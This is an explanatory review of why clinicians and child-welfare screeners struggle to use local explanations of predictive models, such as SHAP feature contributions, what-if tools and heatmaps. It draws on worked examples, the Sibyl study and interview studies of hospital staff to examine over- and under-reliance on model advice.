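# Usability Barriers to Explanations of Clinical Decision-Support Models

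## What is a local explanation, and what would it mean for one to settle a disagreement?

A clinical decision-support model is a computer model that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. It may estimate the chance that someone on a ward will develop sepsis, mark a suspicious region on a chest X-ray or suggest a treatment. Many of these models show an explanation beside each output, such as a ranked list of the patient's data or a coloured overlay on the image. Clinicians often have trouble reading these explanations or acting on them. Researchers treat this as a usability problem. Usability here means how well the intended users can use a tool to make better decisions in the time and setting they have.

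Computer support for medical decisions long predates explanations of the models. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) dates it to the late 1950s, when systems applied fixed rules. Modern systems learn from the records of past patients. A model makes a prediction from data in the hospital's electronic health record, and the clinician sees the result on a screen, sometimes with reasons. A simple model needs no separate explanation, because anyone can read off how much weight it gives to age or blood pressure. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, so a simpler "explanation model" has to stand in for the original (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). The explanation the clinician sees therefore comes from a second calculation, which has approximations of its own.

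Suppose a 78-year-old woman on a medical ward has raised lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The hospital's model puts her risk of needing intensive care within a day at 30%, compared with its average of 10% for all patients (the numbers are invented). Intensive care within a day is the prediction target, the event the developers trained the model to predict. Her age and her lactate are features, the pieces of input data the model uses. Her doctor has just examined her, found her comfortable and talking, and would have put the risk close to 10%. The 30% figure gives him nothing to check. He may have missed something in the data or know something the data doesn't include.

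A local explanation explains why the model gave this output for this patient. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across patients in general, for example that lactate matters more than age over the hospital's whole population. A hospital choosing between two models would want a global explanation. The woman's doctor needs a local one, because a global explanation can mislead at the bedside. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that features that matter globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

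### The forms a local explanation takes

In hospitals, a local explanation is usually a list of feature contributions. A feature contribution is the amount by which one feature raised or lowered the output for this patient, according to an explanation method. The screen usually shows it as a bar. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed sixteen studies, published between 2020 and 2024, of what hospital staff thought of such systems. Seven studies used SHAP, a method for computing contributions, and eight used a display that the review lists only as feature importance (one study used both). The prediction targets included sepsis, delirium and malnutrition.

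Local explanations for images are usually heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the regions that most influenced the model's output. A heatmap doesn't show what about those regions mattered. Grad-CAM, a widely used technique, computes the overlay from the inner workings of the neural network that processes the image. Other techniques blank out patches of the image and record how the output changes, which requires no access to the inside of the model. In one Canadian study in the review, physicians saw a heatmap on chest X-rays, along with a prediction of how severe the patient's COVID-19 would become.

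A system can also show earlier patients who resemble the current one and whose outcomes the hospital has on record. Oncologists in Spain tried a prototype that combined such examples with SHAP to explain the predicted chance of relapse after lung cancer. The clinician has to judge how well the earlier patients match the current one, but this is a familiar kind of judgement.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the output. For the woman on the ward, it might be that the model would have put her below 15% if her lactate had been normal. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, tested an interface with a counterfactual element. It showed a patient's past diagnoses as dots, with blue marking those that had counted towards a predicted heart attack. Yellow dots marked diagnoses that the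 patient did not have but that would have changed the prediction. A short written summary appeared under the prediction. Real products mix forms of explanation in this way, which makes it hard to tell which part of the screen influenced the user.

An explanation can also consist only of written reasons for the output, which users can follow without knowing how to read charts. But *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which users given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible-sounding ones without checking closely whether they were accurate or even consistent.

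### How SHAP divides a prediction among features

The effect of a feature depends on which other features the model already has. With none of the woman's data filled in, the model's expected output is the baseline of 10%. With her lactate alone it is 18%, with her age alone 14%, and with both 30%. Lactate adds 8 points if it is filled in first (10 to 18) and 16 points if it is filled in after age (14 to 30), and neither order is more correct.

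SHAP averages over all the orders. The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a group among players who contributed unequally. In the form that Lundberg and Lee use, the contribution of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *S* is any set of features that does not contain *i*. The term *f*(*S*) is the model's expected output given only the features in *S*, so the square bracket holds the change that *i* makes when it arrives after them. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Two features can arrive in only two orders, so each fraction is one half:

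- lactate: ½ × (18 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 14) = 4 + 8 = 12 points
- age: ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 18) = 2 + 6 = 8 points

The two contributions sum to 20 points, exactly the rise from 10% to 30%. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values combine this property with two others: a missing feature gets a contribution of zero, and if a change to the model increases a feature's effect or leaves it the same, that feature's contribution does not decrease.

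The SHAP contributions, 12 points for lactate and 8 for age, do not show whether the two features interact. In this model, lactate alone adds 8 points and age alone adds 4. The other 8 points arise only when a patient is old and also has a raised lactate, and SHAP splits them equally between the two features. Suppose that in a different model lactate alone gives 22%, age alone 18% and both together 30%. The features in that model do not interact, but their contributions are again 12 and 8, so a doctor looking at the two bars cannot tell which model produced them.

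Real models have more than two features, and the number of terms in the sum grows quickly. Twenty features have more than a million subsets. Software therefore estimates the contributions from samples, often assuming that the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee present independence as an optional simplification, but it is a strong assumption for patients, whose age, kidney function and blood pressure tend to be correlated.

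LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, instead makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The simple model's weights are the explanation. Unlike SHAP's contributions, they need not add up to the difference between the baseline and the output.

With either method, the numbers describe the model, not causes in the patient. Twelve points for lactate means that supplying her lactate value moves the model's expected output by 12 points, averaged over the orders. Lowering her lactate would not necessarily make her safer. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a case from the literature in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and the test data. A model built on those data could give the ID number a large contribution. That would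 accurately describe the model even though it makes no medical sense, and it would be useful because anyone who saw it would know at once that something was wrong. Likewise, a counterfactual change to the record that would lower the score is not necessarily a treatment.

### Disagreement and the two ways of getting it wrong

A disagreement occurs when the clinician's judgement differs from the model's output. Explanations are most needed in these cases, and their advocates have recommended them as the remedy. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated LIME with a patient whom a model classifies as having flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. They wrote that a doctor can use this list to make an informed decision about whether to trust the prediction.

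On the ward this could happen in two ways. The doctor may not have seen the lactate result, which came back after his round. The 12-point bar draws his attention to it, and he rightly raises his own estimate. Or he may know that the nurse took the blood just after the woman had a seizure, which by itself raises lactate for a while. The bar then shows him that the score rests largely on a number he has reason to discount, and he rightly keeps to his own view. In both cases the explanation gives him something specific to compare with what he knows about her.

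He might instead see a tidy chart, take it as a sign that the system is competent, and move towards 30% without comparing anything. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) set out both possibilities in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* before running their experiment. Explanations that make no sense might lead people to reject bad advice, but explanations of any kind might also be taken as a general sign of competence and lead people to accept it. They declined to predict which effect would be larger.

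Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Schemmer and colleagues apply these terms to single cases in which the person first decides alone and then receives the model's advice. A person over-relies by giving up a right decision for wrong advice, and under-relies by keeping a wrong decision despite right advice. The other two outcomes of a disagreement, rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, are good. The scheme excludes cases in which the person and the model agree from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same scheme and exclusion, since nobody can infer reliance from a decision that the advice merely confirmed.

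Researchers use the term "over-reliance" more loosely than this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as accepting incorrect advice, regardless of what the user thought beforehand. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses overall rates, so a person over-relies by following a larger share of recommendations than the share that are correct. The paper's example shows that the same rate can go with very different accuracy. A model is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows it in 7, which looks perfectly calibrated. If the person follows the 7 correct recommendations, they score 100%. If they follow all 3 wrong ones and reject 3 correct ones, they score 40%. The case-by-case definition is therefore the right one for studying what happens in a disagreement.

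How much any explanation could help settle a disagreement depends on the kind of errors the model makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. If all of a model's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow whichever is right more often, the person or the model, and no explanation could improve on that. An error caused by a blood sample taken after a seizure is systematic, but nobody knows in advance how many of a given model's errors are.

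### Weight of advice

Many outputs are percentages and not verdicts, and then a clinician can give way in part. Psychologists who study advice between people measure this with the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first judgement and the advice that the user moves after seeing the advice. With *I* for the initial estimate, *A* for the advice and *F* for the final estimate,

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|F-I|}{|A-I|}$$

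A clinician who starts at 40%, receives advice of 80% and ends at 60% has moved 20 points out of a possible 40, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice didn't change the estimate, and 1 means the clinician adopted it fully. If the first estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case drops out. Because the formula uses absolute values, a clinician who reacts against the advice and goes from 40% down to 20% also scores 0.5.

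Panigutti and colleagues used the measure in 2022 with 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors. Each estimated the chance of a future heart attack for two comparable patients, before and after seeing the model's advice, once with an explanation and once without. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without. At the median, someone who began at 40% would have ended near 59% with the explanation and stayed at 40% without it. Participants' estimates shifted more with the explanation even though many of them disliked it and their stated trust in the system was no higher.

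That is good evidence that the explanation was persuasive, but not that it helped anyone judge the advice, because the researchers had chosen only patients for whom the model was right. The weight of advice measures how far participants moved towards the advice, which is good only when the advice is correct. Here it always was, so a participant who would have followed any advice got the same credit as one who had weighed the reasons. Panigutti and colleagues named wrong advice as a topic for future work.

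### One hundred cases

The problem is easiest to see in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to send a patient to intensive care. Suppose a clinician and a model each judge 100 patients. Both are right in 60 cases, only the clinician is right in 10, only the model is right in 20, and both are wrong in 10. Alone, the clinician is right in 70 cases and the model in 80. They disagree in 30 cases, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time.

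The clinician defers to the model in half of the disagreements when there is no explanation and in 80% of them when there is one. With an explanation, the clinician defers equally often whether the model is right or wrong.

| | Cases | Correct at 50% yielding | Correct at 80% yielding | Correct if every disagreement goes the right way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the clinician right | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
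| Only the model right | 20 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 78 | 90 |

Accuracy rises from 75 to 78, so the explanation would look successful in a trial that reported only accuracy. But the clinician is no better at telling right advice from wrong. Under-reliance falls from 10 cases to 4, while over-reliance rises from 5 to 8. The measure of reliance quality that Schoeffer and colleagues propose, which runs from 0 to 1, is one third in both conditions. At 50% yielding, the clinician overrides the model 15 times and is right 5 times; at 80%, the clinician overrides it 6 times and is right twice.

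The whole gain arises because this model is right in two out of three disagreements. If the numbers were swapped, so that only the clinician was right in 20 cases and only the model in 10, the same explanation with the same effect on behaviour would lower accuracy from 75 to 72. Indiscriminate yielding also cannot make the pair more accurate than its better member. In the original example, a clinician who always yields scores 80, the same as the model alone, and so adds nothing to its accuracy.

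If an explanation settled the disagreements, the clinician would yield in the 20 cases where the model is right and stand firm in the 10 where it is wrong, for a total of 90 correct decisions. The other 10 decisions would still be wrong, since nothing in those cases alerts anyone to a problem. An explanation that helped only a little, so that the clinician yielded to 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, would also produce a total of 78, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from the explanation that merely persuades.

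Experiments outside medicine have produced similar results. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes a group of studies in which people did better with explained advice than alone or with unexplained advice, though never better than the model by itself. It suggests that the explanations may have led people to trust the model blindly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with a model that was right in 75% of trials. Written explanations raised accuracy, but they also led people to follow both right and wrong advice more often. Pricing used cars is very different from medicine, but the pattern is the same as in the hundred cases. When a model is right three times out of four, following it more often can be enough to raise accuracy.

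### What a study has to record

A study must report results for right and wrong advice separately to distinguish persuasion from judgement. Schemmer and colleagues do this with two ratios. The switching ratio is the share of cases in which the person switches, among those where their first decision was wrong and the advice was right. The holding ratio is the share in which the person keeps their first decision, among those where it was right and the advice was wrong. In the hundred-case example, the explanation raises the switching ratio from 0.5 to 0.8 but lowers the holding ratio from 0.5 to 0.2. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off in practice. Explanations containing examples raised switching to right advice by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered resistance to wrong advice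 by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide, but a single accuracy figure would have hidden both effects.

An experiment also needs enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 86% accuracy. It would have been wrong on about two of 16 randomly chosen reviews, so they selected 8 that it got right and 8 that it got wrong. As a result, the participants' overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use, where bad advice is rarer.

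Both ratios require the clinician to make a first judgement before seeing the advice. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a clinician who ends up sharing the model's mistake made it because of the advice or unaided. In the hundred cases at 50% yielding, the clinician's final answer matches wrong advice 15 times, but the advice changes the clinician's answer in only 5 of those.

Schoeffer and colleagues object that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many workplaces the advice is on the screen from the start. The objection is fair, so such experiments may understate how readily clinicians give way to the advice in practice. It matters less when comparing clinicians who see an explanation with clinicians who do not, provided that both groups answer before seeing the advice. A study meant to show that an explanation settles disagreements has to record that first judgement,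 because otherwise it cannot identify which cases were disagreements.

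## Which usability problems were first listed, and how was the list tested?

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) drew up an early list of usability problems from published research. The list named local explanations as the only remedy for disagreements. The researchers then looked for the same problems among child welfare screeners in Colorado who were about to start using a risk model. These screeners are not clinicians. They decide whether a report of possible child abuse should lead to an investigation.

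The study still bears on clinical tools because the working conditions are similar. Screeners are experts in their field but have no training in data science, and they have minutes for each case. If they miss abuse, a child goes on suffering and may die, while a needless investigation can cause a family lasting distress and lead to the parents losing their jobs. Zytek and colleagues only speculate that their lessons carry over to other fields with these conditions. Not all of medicine shares them. Many clinicians have hours to decide, and most can examine the patient, whereas a screener works from a written account of a phone call.

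In the county studied, a team spends five to ten minutes on each report. Most of that time goes to the details of the case, and the discussion that leads to a decision takes a minute or two. The team weighs what it calls risk factors, such as a very young child, against protective factors, such as a mother who has taken steps to keep a violent partner away.

The model gives the team a score from 1 to 20 that predicts whether the child will be removed from home within two years. It is a regression on 461 features, including the parents' ages, earlier reports about the child and past court cases, but not the caller's account of what happened. Screeners therefore always have information that the model lacks, as did the doctor who knew that his patient's blood sample followed a seizure.

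### Seven problems from 55 papers

Before going to Colorado, the researchers reviewed 55 papers on machine learning and its explanation. Three of the researchers grouped the difficulties described in those papers into seven problems and matched each with possible remedies.

| Problem | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Lack of trust in the model | Global explanations, local explanations, performance measures, past predictions and their results |
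| Difficulty reconciling disagreements between person and model | Local explanations |
| Unclear consequences of acting on the prediction | Cost-benefit analysis, past predictions and their results |
| Lack of accountability, or of protection from it | Local explanations, performance measures |
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or oversimplification | Global explanations, local explanations, fairness measures, past predictions and their results |
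| Confusing prediction target | Cost-benefit analysis, further study of what the target means in practice |
| Unhelpful prediction target | Retraining the model on a different target |

These problems can also arise in a hospital. A doctor who reads that a patient has a 30% risk of needing intensive care may not know whether the figure includes planned transfers after surgery, which makes the prediction target confusing. If he needs to know whether the patient would benefit from more fluids, the target is unhelpful, however clearly the screen defines it. Explaining the 30% doesn't fix that, and the table rightly lists a new model as the solution instead.

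The list is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence for it is limited. Zytek and colleagues don't give their search terms or report how many of the 55 papers mentioned each problem, so readers can't tell which problems are common and which are rare. They call the list a sample and ask for a fuller investigation across fields.

The entry for disagreements looks too narrow. Someone who disagrees with a model could also use its track record on similar cases or a measure of its certainty, but the table includes neither. In her doctoral thesis, *Systems for Usable Machine Learning*, Zytek (2025) later recommended both, arguing that they can help people see when to follow the model and when to go with their own judgement.

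### What the case review found

The researchers watched a simulated case review by video to see which of the seven problems arose in practice. Nineteen screeners and supervisors split into three teams of the usual size. Each team decided seven to nine real past reports from the county, seeing the risk score for each but no explanation of it. The researchers then interviewed the teams about how they had used each score.

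Four problems appeared. The teams did not trust the score and tended to ignore it when it contradicted their intuition. When asked whether one score had made them reconsider, a team said it had not, and that they were only surprised it was so low. The teams also had no settled way of handling disagreements with the score. Sometimes they ignored it, and sometimes they tried to justify it by guessing how the model worked. One high score did prompt a team to review the family's history again.

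The prediction target also confused them. One team said it did not understand the score well enough to use it accurately. The last problem was ethical. The same team worried that a number could be dangerous if people looked at nothing else.

The confusion about the target is understandable because a scale like this is easy to misread. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a similar model in an unnamed Colorado county. A score of 15 out of 20 corresponded to a 14% chance of removal, and a score of 20 to a 48% chance. The screen showed the percentage in a corner, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

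The first two problems rest largely on the same behaviour, which weakens the evidence for them. A team that ignored a score it disagreed with counted as both lacking trust and having difficulty with disagreements. Whether ignoring the score was under-reliance or good judgement depends on whether the model was right, and the researchers don't report what happened to the children. Zytek adds that nobody had filtered the reports, so the screeners may have remembered some of them.

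The researchers ruled out the other three problems. Accountability was not an issue, they wrote, because human decision-makers in this field are always accountable. The screeners understood the consequences of a decision from their training. The prediction target was helpful because the developers had built the model specifically to provide relevant information.

These are mostly arguments from how the system was set up, and two of them are open to doubt. The table entry also covers "protections from accountability", which people who carry all the blame for a decision may want most. The developers' intentions don't show that the model's target suited the screeners. (Vaithianathan, who developed the model, was one of the study's authors.) *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports the opposite in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used a similar tool since 2016. Workers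 there were concerned with a child's short-term safety, whereas the model predicted indirect signs of risk over a much longer period.

Removal from home is also a decision by the authorities, so it is an imperfect measure of harm to the child. Many clinical targets have the same weakness. For example, admission to intensive care depends on how ill the patient is, but also on who decides and whether a bed is free. Problems that didn't appear among these 19 people may therefore still matter in hospitals, where later researchers have asked clinicians directly.

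### The five interfaces

The researchers then asked the screeners what they would like to see beside the score. They were confident that they wanted to know why the model had made its prediction, and thought it would help to know how much each feature mattered. They were also interested in what could change about a child to lower the risk, but they couldn't learn this from the model because it wasn't trained on causes. Some screeners wanted to see similar past cases, but others thought this would be too much to take in.

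The researchers used these answers and the list of problems to design five interfaces, which together made up a tool called Sibyl. One interface, Case-Specific Details, showed how much each feature contributed to the child's score, as calculated with SHAP. Red bars pointing right marked features that raised the score, and blue bars pointing left marked features that lowered it. The researchers expected this interface to help with all four problems. They expected it to help with disagreements by showing where the model's reasoning differed from the screener's and drawing attention to facts that one of them had missed or misused.

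The Sandbox was a what-if tool that let users change up to four features and see the new score. A table also showed the score that would result from reversing each yes-or-no feature on its own. A screener who thought a particular feature explained a high score could test this by changing it. When the researchers showed their designs to the screeners, some screeners feared that users would read the results as advice on what to do for the family. They thought the page would be more useful in supervision after a decision than while making one.

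The Similar Cases page showed the histories of past children whose features resembled the current child's. The screeners objected firmly, because their profession discourages deciding one case by its similarity to another, which can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. The researchers had expected the page to build trust, but they left it out of the user studies. Hospitals might well differ, because comparing a patient with earlier ones is a normal part of clinical reasoning.

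The other two interfaces described the model as a whole. Global Factor Importance ranked each feature by how much the model's performance fell when that feature's values were shuffled among the cases. Factor Distributions showed what past children with a given score were like and what share of them the authorities had removed from home. The screeners thought both pages had too much information to use during a decision but could serve for training.

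### What users said was helpful

Two user studies followed. The first had 12 participants from data science and social science with no screening experience, and was mainly meant to find basic faults without using up the screeners' time. The second had 13 of the screeners. Everyone watched a short video about the tool and then received seven case descriptions, each with a risk score and the interfaces. For each case, they chose whether to investigate, rated their confidence and their trust in the prediction, and ticked the explanations that had helped. Not everyone finished all seven cases, so the first study produced 75 case analyses and the second produced 73.

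The percentages below are the shares of case analyses in which participants called an interface helpful.

| Interface | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details (feature contributions) | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Factor Distributions | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox (what-if tool) | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Global Factor Importance | 0% | 0% |

Feature contributions did much better than the alternatives. *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, an MIT news article (Zewe, 2021), reported that over 90% of the screeners found the page useful, but the figure is a share of cases, not of screeners. The researchers suggest that screeners had no time for a second page, that general information about the model helps little in the middle of a case, and that a what-if tool helps only someone who already has a what-if question.

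Part of the gap may exist because Case-Specific Details was the default page, so participants saw it without looking for it. The experts also came from the group that had helped design the tool over the previous year. Zytek later warned against relying on this kind of approval. In her experience, people shown a proposed explanation tend to say they like it, because they can ignore information they don't need and find it hard to imagine using something they have never had. She recommends watching them complete tasks instead. Participants in the user studies were given tasks, but the helpfulness figures still reflect their opinions.

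The two groups also used the model differently, which is a further reason not to read much into those opinions. Non-experts said that the score had influenced their decision "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for experts. One non-expert didn't understand a case at all and deferred completely to the model. Another used the score to justify closing a case without looking through the factors in detail. Yet the two groups called the feature contributions helpful almost equally often, so these ratings can't show whether anyone used the model well.

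### Why the screeners trusted a prediction

After each case, the screeners could also write down what made them trust the model more or less. The researchers sorted 53 of these answers by theme. Forty-one came from cases where the screener trusted the prediction at least moderately, and 12 from cases where the screener trusted it little or not at all.

The most common single reason for trust, given in 10 answers, was that the score agreed with the screener's own intuition. In three more answers, the reason was that the explanation agreed with it. Another 21 answers referred to the feature contributions: eight to seeing the risk and protective factors at all, eight to particular factors on the page, and five to the number of factors. In her thesis, Zytek describes the theme of particular factors as agreement with whether a factor was listed as risk or protective. On that reading, about half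 of the 41 reasons for trust were forms of agreement.

An expert's intuition is usually worth something, so it is natural and reasonable for a screener to trust the model when it agrees with her. But if she relies on agreement, she will distrust the model when it could correct her and trust it when they are both wrong.

The five answers about the number of factors point to another difficulty, which is that counting bars is a poor way to read SHAP output. One large contribution can outweigh many small ones, yet one screener gave "very few risk factors" as a reason for trusting the score.

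Reasons for distrust were fewer and more varied. In three answers, the score went against the screener's intuition. In three others, the model had left out something important; one screener, for example, thought the case was one for the police. Two said that the weighting was wrong, because young children left alone were still a concern whatever the family's past involvement with the agency. The five answers about omissions and weighting come closest in the study to the hoped-for use of an explanation, in which a person compares the model's reasons with what they know and finds a specific fault.

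Two screeners found the information confusing, and one of them mentioned discrepancies between the report and the tool. The study's design may have caused some of these discrepancies. To protect privacy, the researchers changed the names in real callers' accounts and paired the accounts with artificial feature values, which a program had generated to resemble the county's records.

### Faults in the display

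The study's most durable results concern details of the screen. The screeners found the regression confusing, mainly because of its features, although researchers often call models of this kind interpretable without further help.

The first version listed too many features. It showed all of the more than 400, many of which had a weight of zero or close to it. One participant wanted to see only the risk and protective factors that mattered. The revised version shows the ten largest contributions and the rest on request.

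Some features overlapped. The child's age appeared both as a number and as a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the child was under one year old or between one and three. One of these yes-or-no features could have a large contribution while the age in years had almost none, which looked like a contradiction. In the Sandbox, a user could change the age group without changing the age, and get a score for a child who could not exist. The researchers merged each group of overlapping features into one feature and added up their contributions, which is valid with SHAP because the total stays the same.

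Participants also found the wording of yes-or-no features hard to interpret. The screen showed a description followed by True or False, which matched the way the model stores its data, but readers had to work out what it meant for "child has siblings" to be false. The revised version gives only true statements, such as that the child does not have siblings.

Missing data caused a different problem. One participant saw a large blue bar for the fact that two parents had no date of birth on record, and could not imagine how this was protective. The bar means only that the missing dates lowered the score, perhaps because families with gaps in their records have had less contact with the agency. The labels added to the confusion. The researchers had replaced "positive" and "negative" contributions with "risk" and "protective" factors, because a positive contribution sounds like good news but here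 means higher risk. The screeners knew the new terms, but these suggest a cause in the family.

Zewe describes a related problem. Three earlier reports of abuse may lower a child's score, because the contribution is relative to the average child in the database, who may have had more. A screener who sees these reports listed as protective could well conclude that the model is broken when it is working correctly. A doctor on a kidney ward could make the same mistake, since a moderately abnormal blood test may count in a patient's favour if most other patients' results are worse.

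Rewording solves only some of this. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) points out that people had chosen the model's features by hand and described them in plain language, which is what researchers usually mean by interpretable. Yet features that seemed unrelated to the prediction target, such as whether the family received food aid, still puzzled screeners. *Pyreal* (2023) describes a program that makes the simpler repairs, such as merging split categories and turning false statements into true ones by negating them.

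These repairs also make the display somewhat less faithful to the model's actual calculation. Zytek and colleagues accept this because their users wanted information about the case and had almost no interest in the model. The model used both whether a child was an infant and whether the child had ever been in juvenile detention, and screeners found the second factor pointless for infants. Zytek leaves open whether it would be acceptable to hide such factors if people then made better decisions.

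### Did the explanations settle disagreements?

After the study, senior author Veeramachaneni told Zewe that screeners want information that helps them reconcile their disagreements with the model or confirms their intuition. This fairly describes what they asked for, but the study did not and could not show that feature contributions provided it.

Participants saw the score together with the case description, so the study has no record of their judgement before seeing it. Nobody decided cases without the explanations, so even the evidence for a change in trust is self-reported. Because the feature values were artificial, decisions could not be checked against real outcomes. Zytek and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation and say that they did not measure how good the decisions were.

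The researchers' observations count, if anything, against the claim. They had thought people might use explanations to correct a faulty step in the model's logic, but saw no sign of it. Screeners who believed the model was wrong about a case tended to discount it altogether. The researchers suggest this was because the screeners lacked the time, analysed every case thoroughly themselves, and were already uneasy about the model. But the same habit had appeared in the case review, before there were any explanations, and was listed as a problem that explanations were supposed to solve.

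The paper left measuring the tool's effect on decisions and on the listed problems to future work. In 2021 the team planned a quantitative study with real cases, followed by deployment. Four years later Zytek reported that the tool had not been evaluated in actual use. The county's IT staff did not know the software framework behind the tool, and nobody could commit to maintaining it. Supervisors had also objected to a trial that would give only half the screeners the explanations, because the other half would lack information that might help a child. By then Zytek had become more guarded about explanations, writing that they are often insufficient and can mislead, for example when a what-if result looks like a statement about causes.

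Grimon and Mills have since run a trial of the score itself. From November 2020 to March 2022, screening teams in their county could see a risk score for a randomly selected group of families. The trial covered 4,681 children across both groups. The teams knew what kind of information the model used, but the screen showed no reasons for individual scores. Children in the group with visible scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated about the same share of families as before. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

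The teams did not simply follow the score. Their notes suggest that the score drew their attention to things the model did not cover, such as recent changes in the family's circumstances. Experts in a hurry were thus able to make good use of a risk score without a local explanation. No group in the trial saw feature contributions, so it is unknown whether they would have added anything.

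## Which problems do clinicians report?

The Colorado screeners were not clinicians and had not yet used their model at work. Other researchers have shown hospital staff predictions with explanations and asked for their opinions. Van Dort and colleagues searched three databases for such studies up to June 2024, excluding any that asked for opinions before there was a system to show. Thirteen of the 1,232 papers they screened qualified, and they found three more through reference lists.

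All sixteen studies used interviews or focus groups. The reviewers extracted 338 findings, sorted them into themes they developed as they read, and counted how many studies each theme appeared in. Each study adds one to a theme's count whether a single nurse mentioned it or the whole group did, so the counts show how widespread a complaint is across studies but not how much it matters.

### Alarms, old data and patchy training

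Staff generally found the systems useful, especially for less experienced doctors and on night shifts. Many of their complaints were about the model or how it fitted into their day, rather than the explanation. The model's performance came up in 13 studies, and workflow and training came up in nine each.

Clinicians in several settings had little time. Staff on a children's intensive care unit, who tested a prototype that predicted deaths, had to decide quickly and could not spend long with a display. One mentioned the "mental gymnastics" of working out what the display meant at three in the morning. Staff also wanted the model inside the electronic health record, with prompts for action appearing when they could act on them.

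Clinicians also report losing time to false alarms. In a Danish study of a tool that predicted dangerous heart rhythms, a clinician described an alarm with so many false positives that the staff chose not to use it. Dietitians at an American hospital network reported a milder problem. Their malnutrition model sometimes gave high scores to patients with a high body mass index, and the dietitians had to review these patients even when their charts made malnutrition seem unlikely.

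Old or missing data also made staff doubt the output. The malnutrition score ran at set times of day, sometimes before key information was in the record. A user of a different tool that predicted deterioration on the ward said the documentation was not always up to date. A local explanation could help by showing which value to check, though the clinician would also need to know how old that value is.

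Training was uneven. One user of the deterioration tool had received little training and did not feel able to use it fully. Dietitians taught by the data science team had a different understanding from those taught by a manager. The developers of an intensive care prototype needed so long to explain it to staff that the explanation itself seemed to be a barrier to using it.

Clinicians in five studies raised concerns about professional autonomy. A German kidney doctor expected trouble if a patient learned that the computer's recommendation differed from the doctor's. Users of a sepsis model feared that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even where the clinician disagreed, and that patients would get treatment they did not need. Some staff also worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, and one said they had already seen this happen.

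### What clinicians want an explanation for

In nine of the sixteen studies, staff wanted explanations to check the output. The dietitians, for example, looked at the factors behind a score when they doubted it. The German kidney doctors said that if they could not follow the reasons for a recommendation, they would go back to their own assessment. That is a sensible rule, but it leads to under-reliance when the model is right and the explanation is confusing.

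Checking a model's output is useful only if it can reveal mistakes, and it may not. A 2025 survey by Gambetti and colleagues, which covers 16 evaluations with users, describes a 2022 study of technicians who review a model's sleep-stage classifications. The technicians wanted explanations to confirm that the model was correct, and they found the explanations convincing. But the explanations failed to reveal the ambiguous predictions, which a reviewer most needs to find.

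Staff in eight of Van Dort's studies wanted something they could act on. They asked for recommended next steps and, in some studies, for the features that treatment could change. One participant had no use for a history of high blood pressure because nobody can do anything about it. This is probably the widest gap between what clinicians want and what explanations offer, since feature contributions do not show what treatment would change. Van Dort and colleagues note that developers did not design most of the models or explanations for this use. They suggest that developers explain the intended use better, but doubt that a warning about limits would satisfy staff who want to know what to do.

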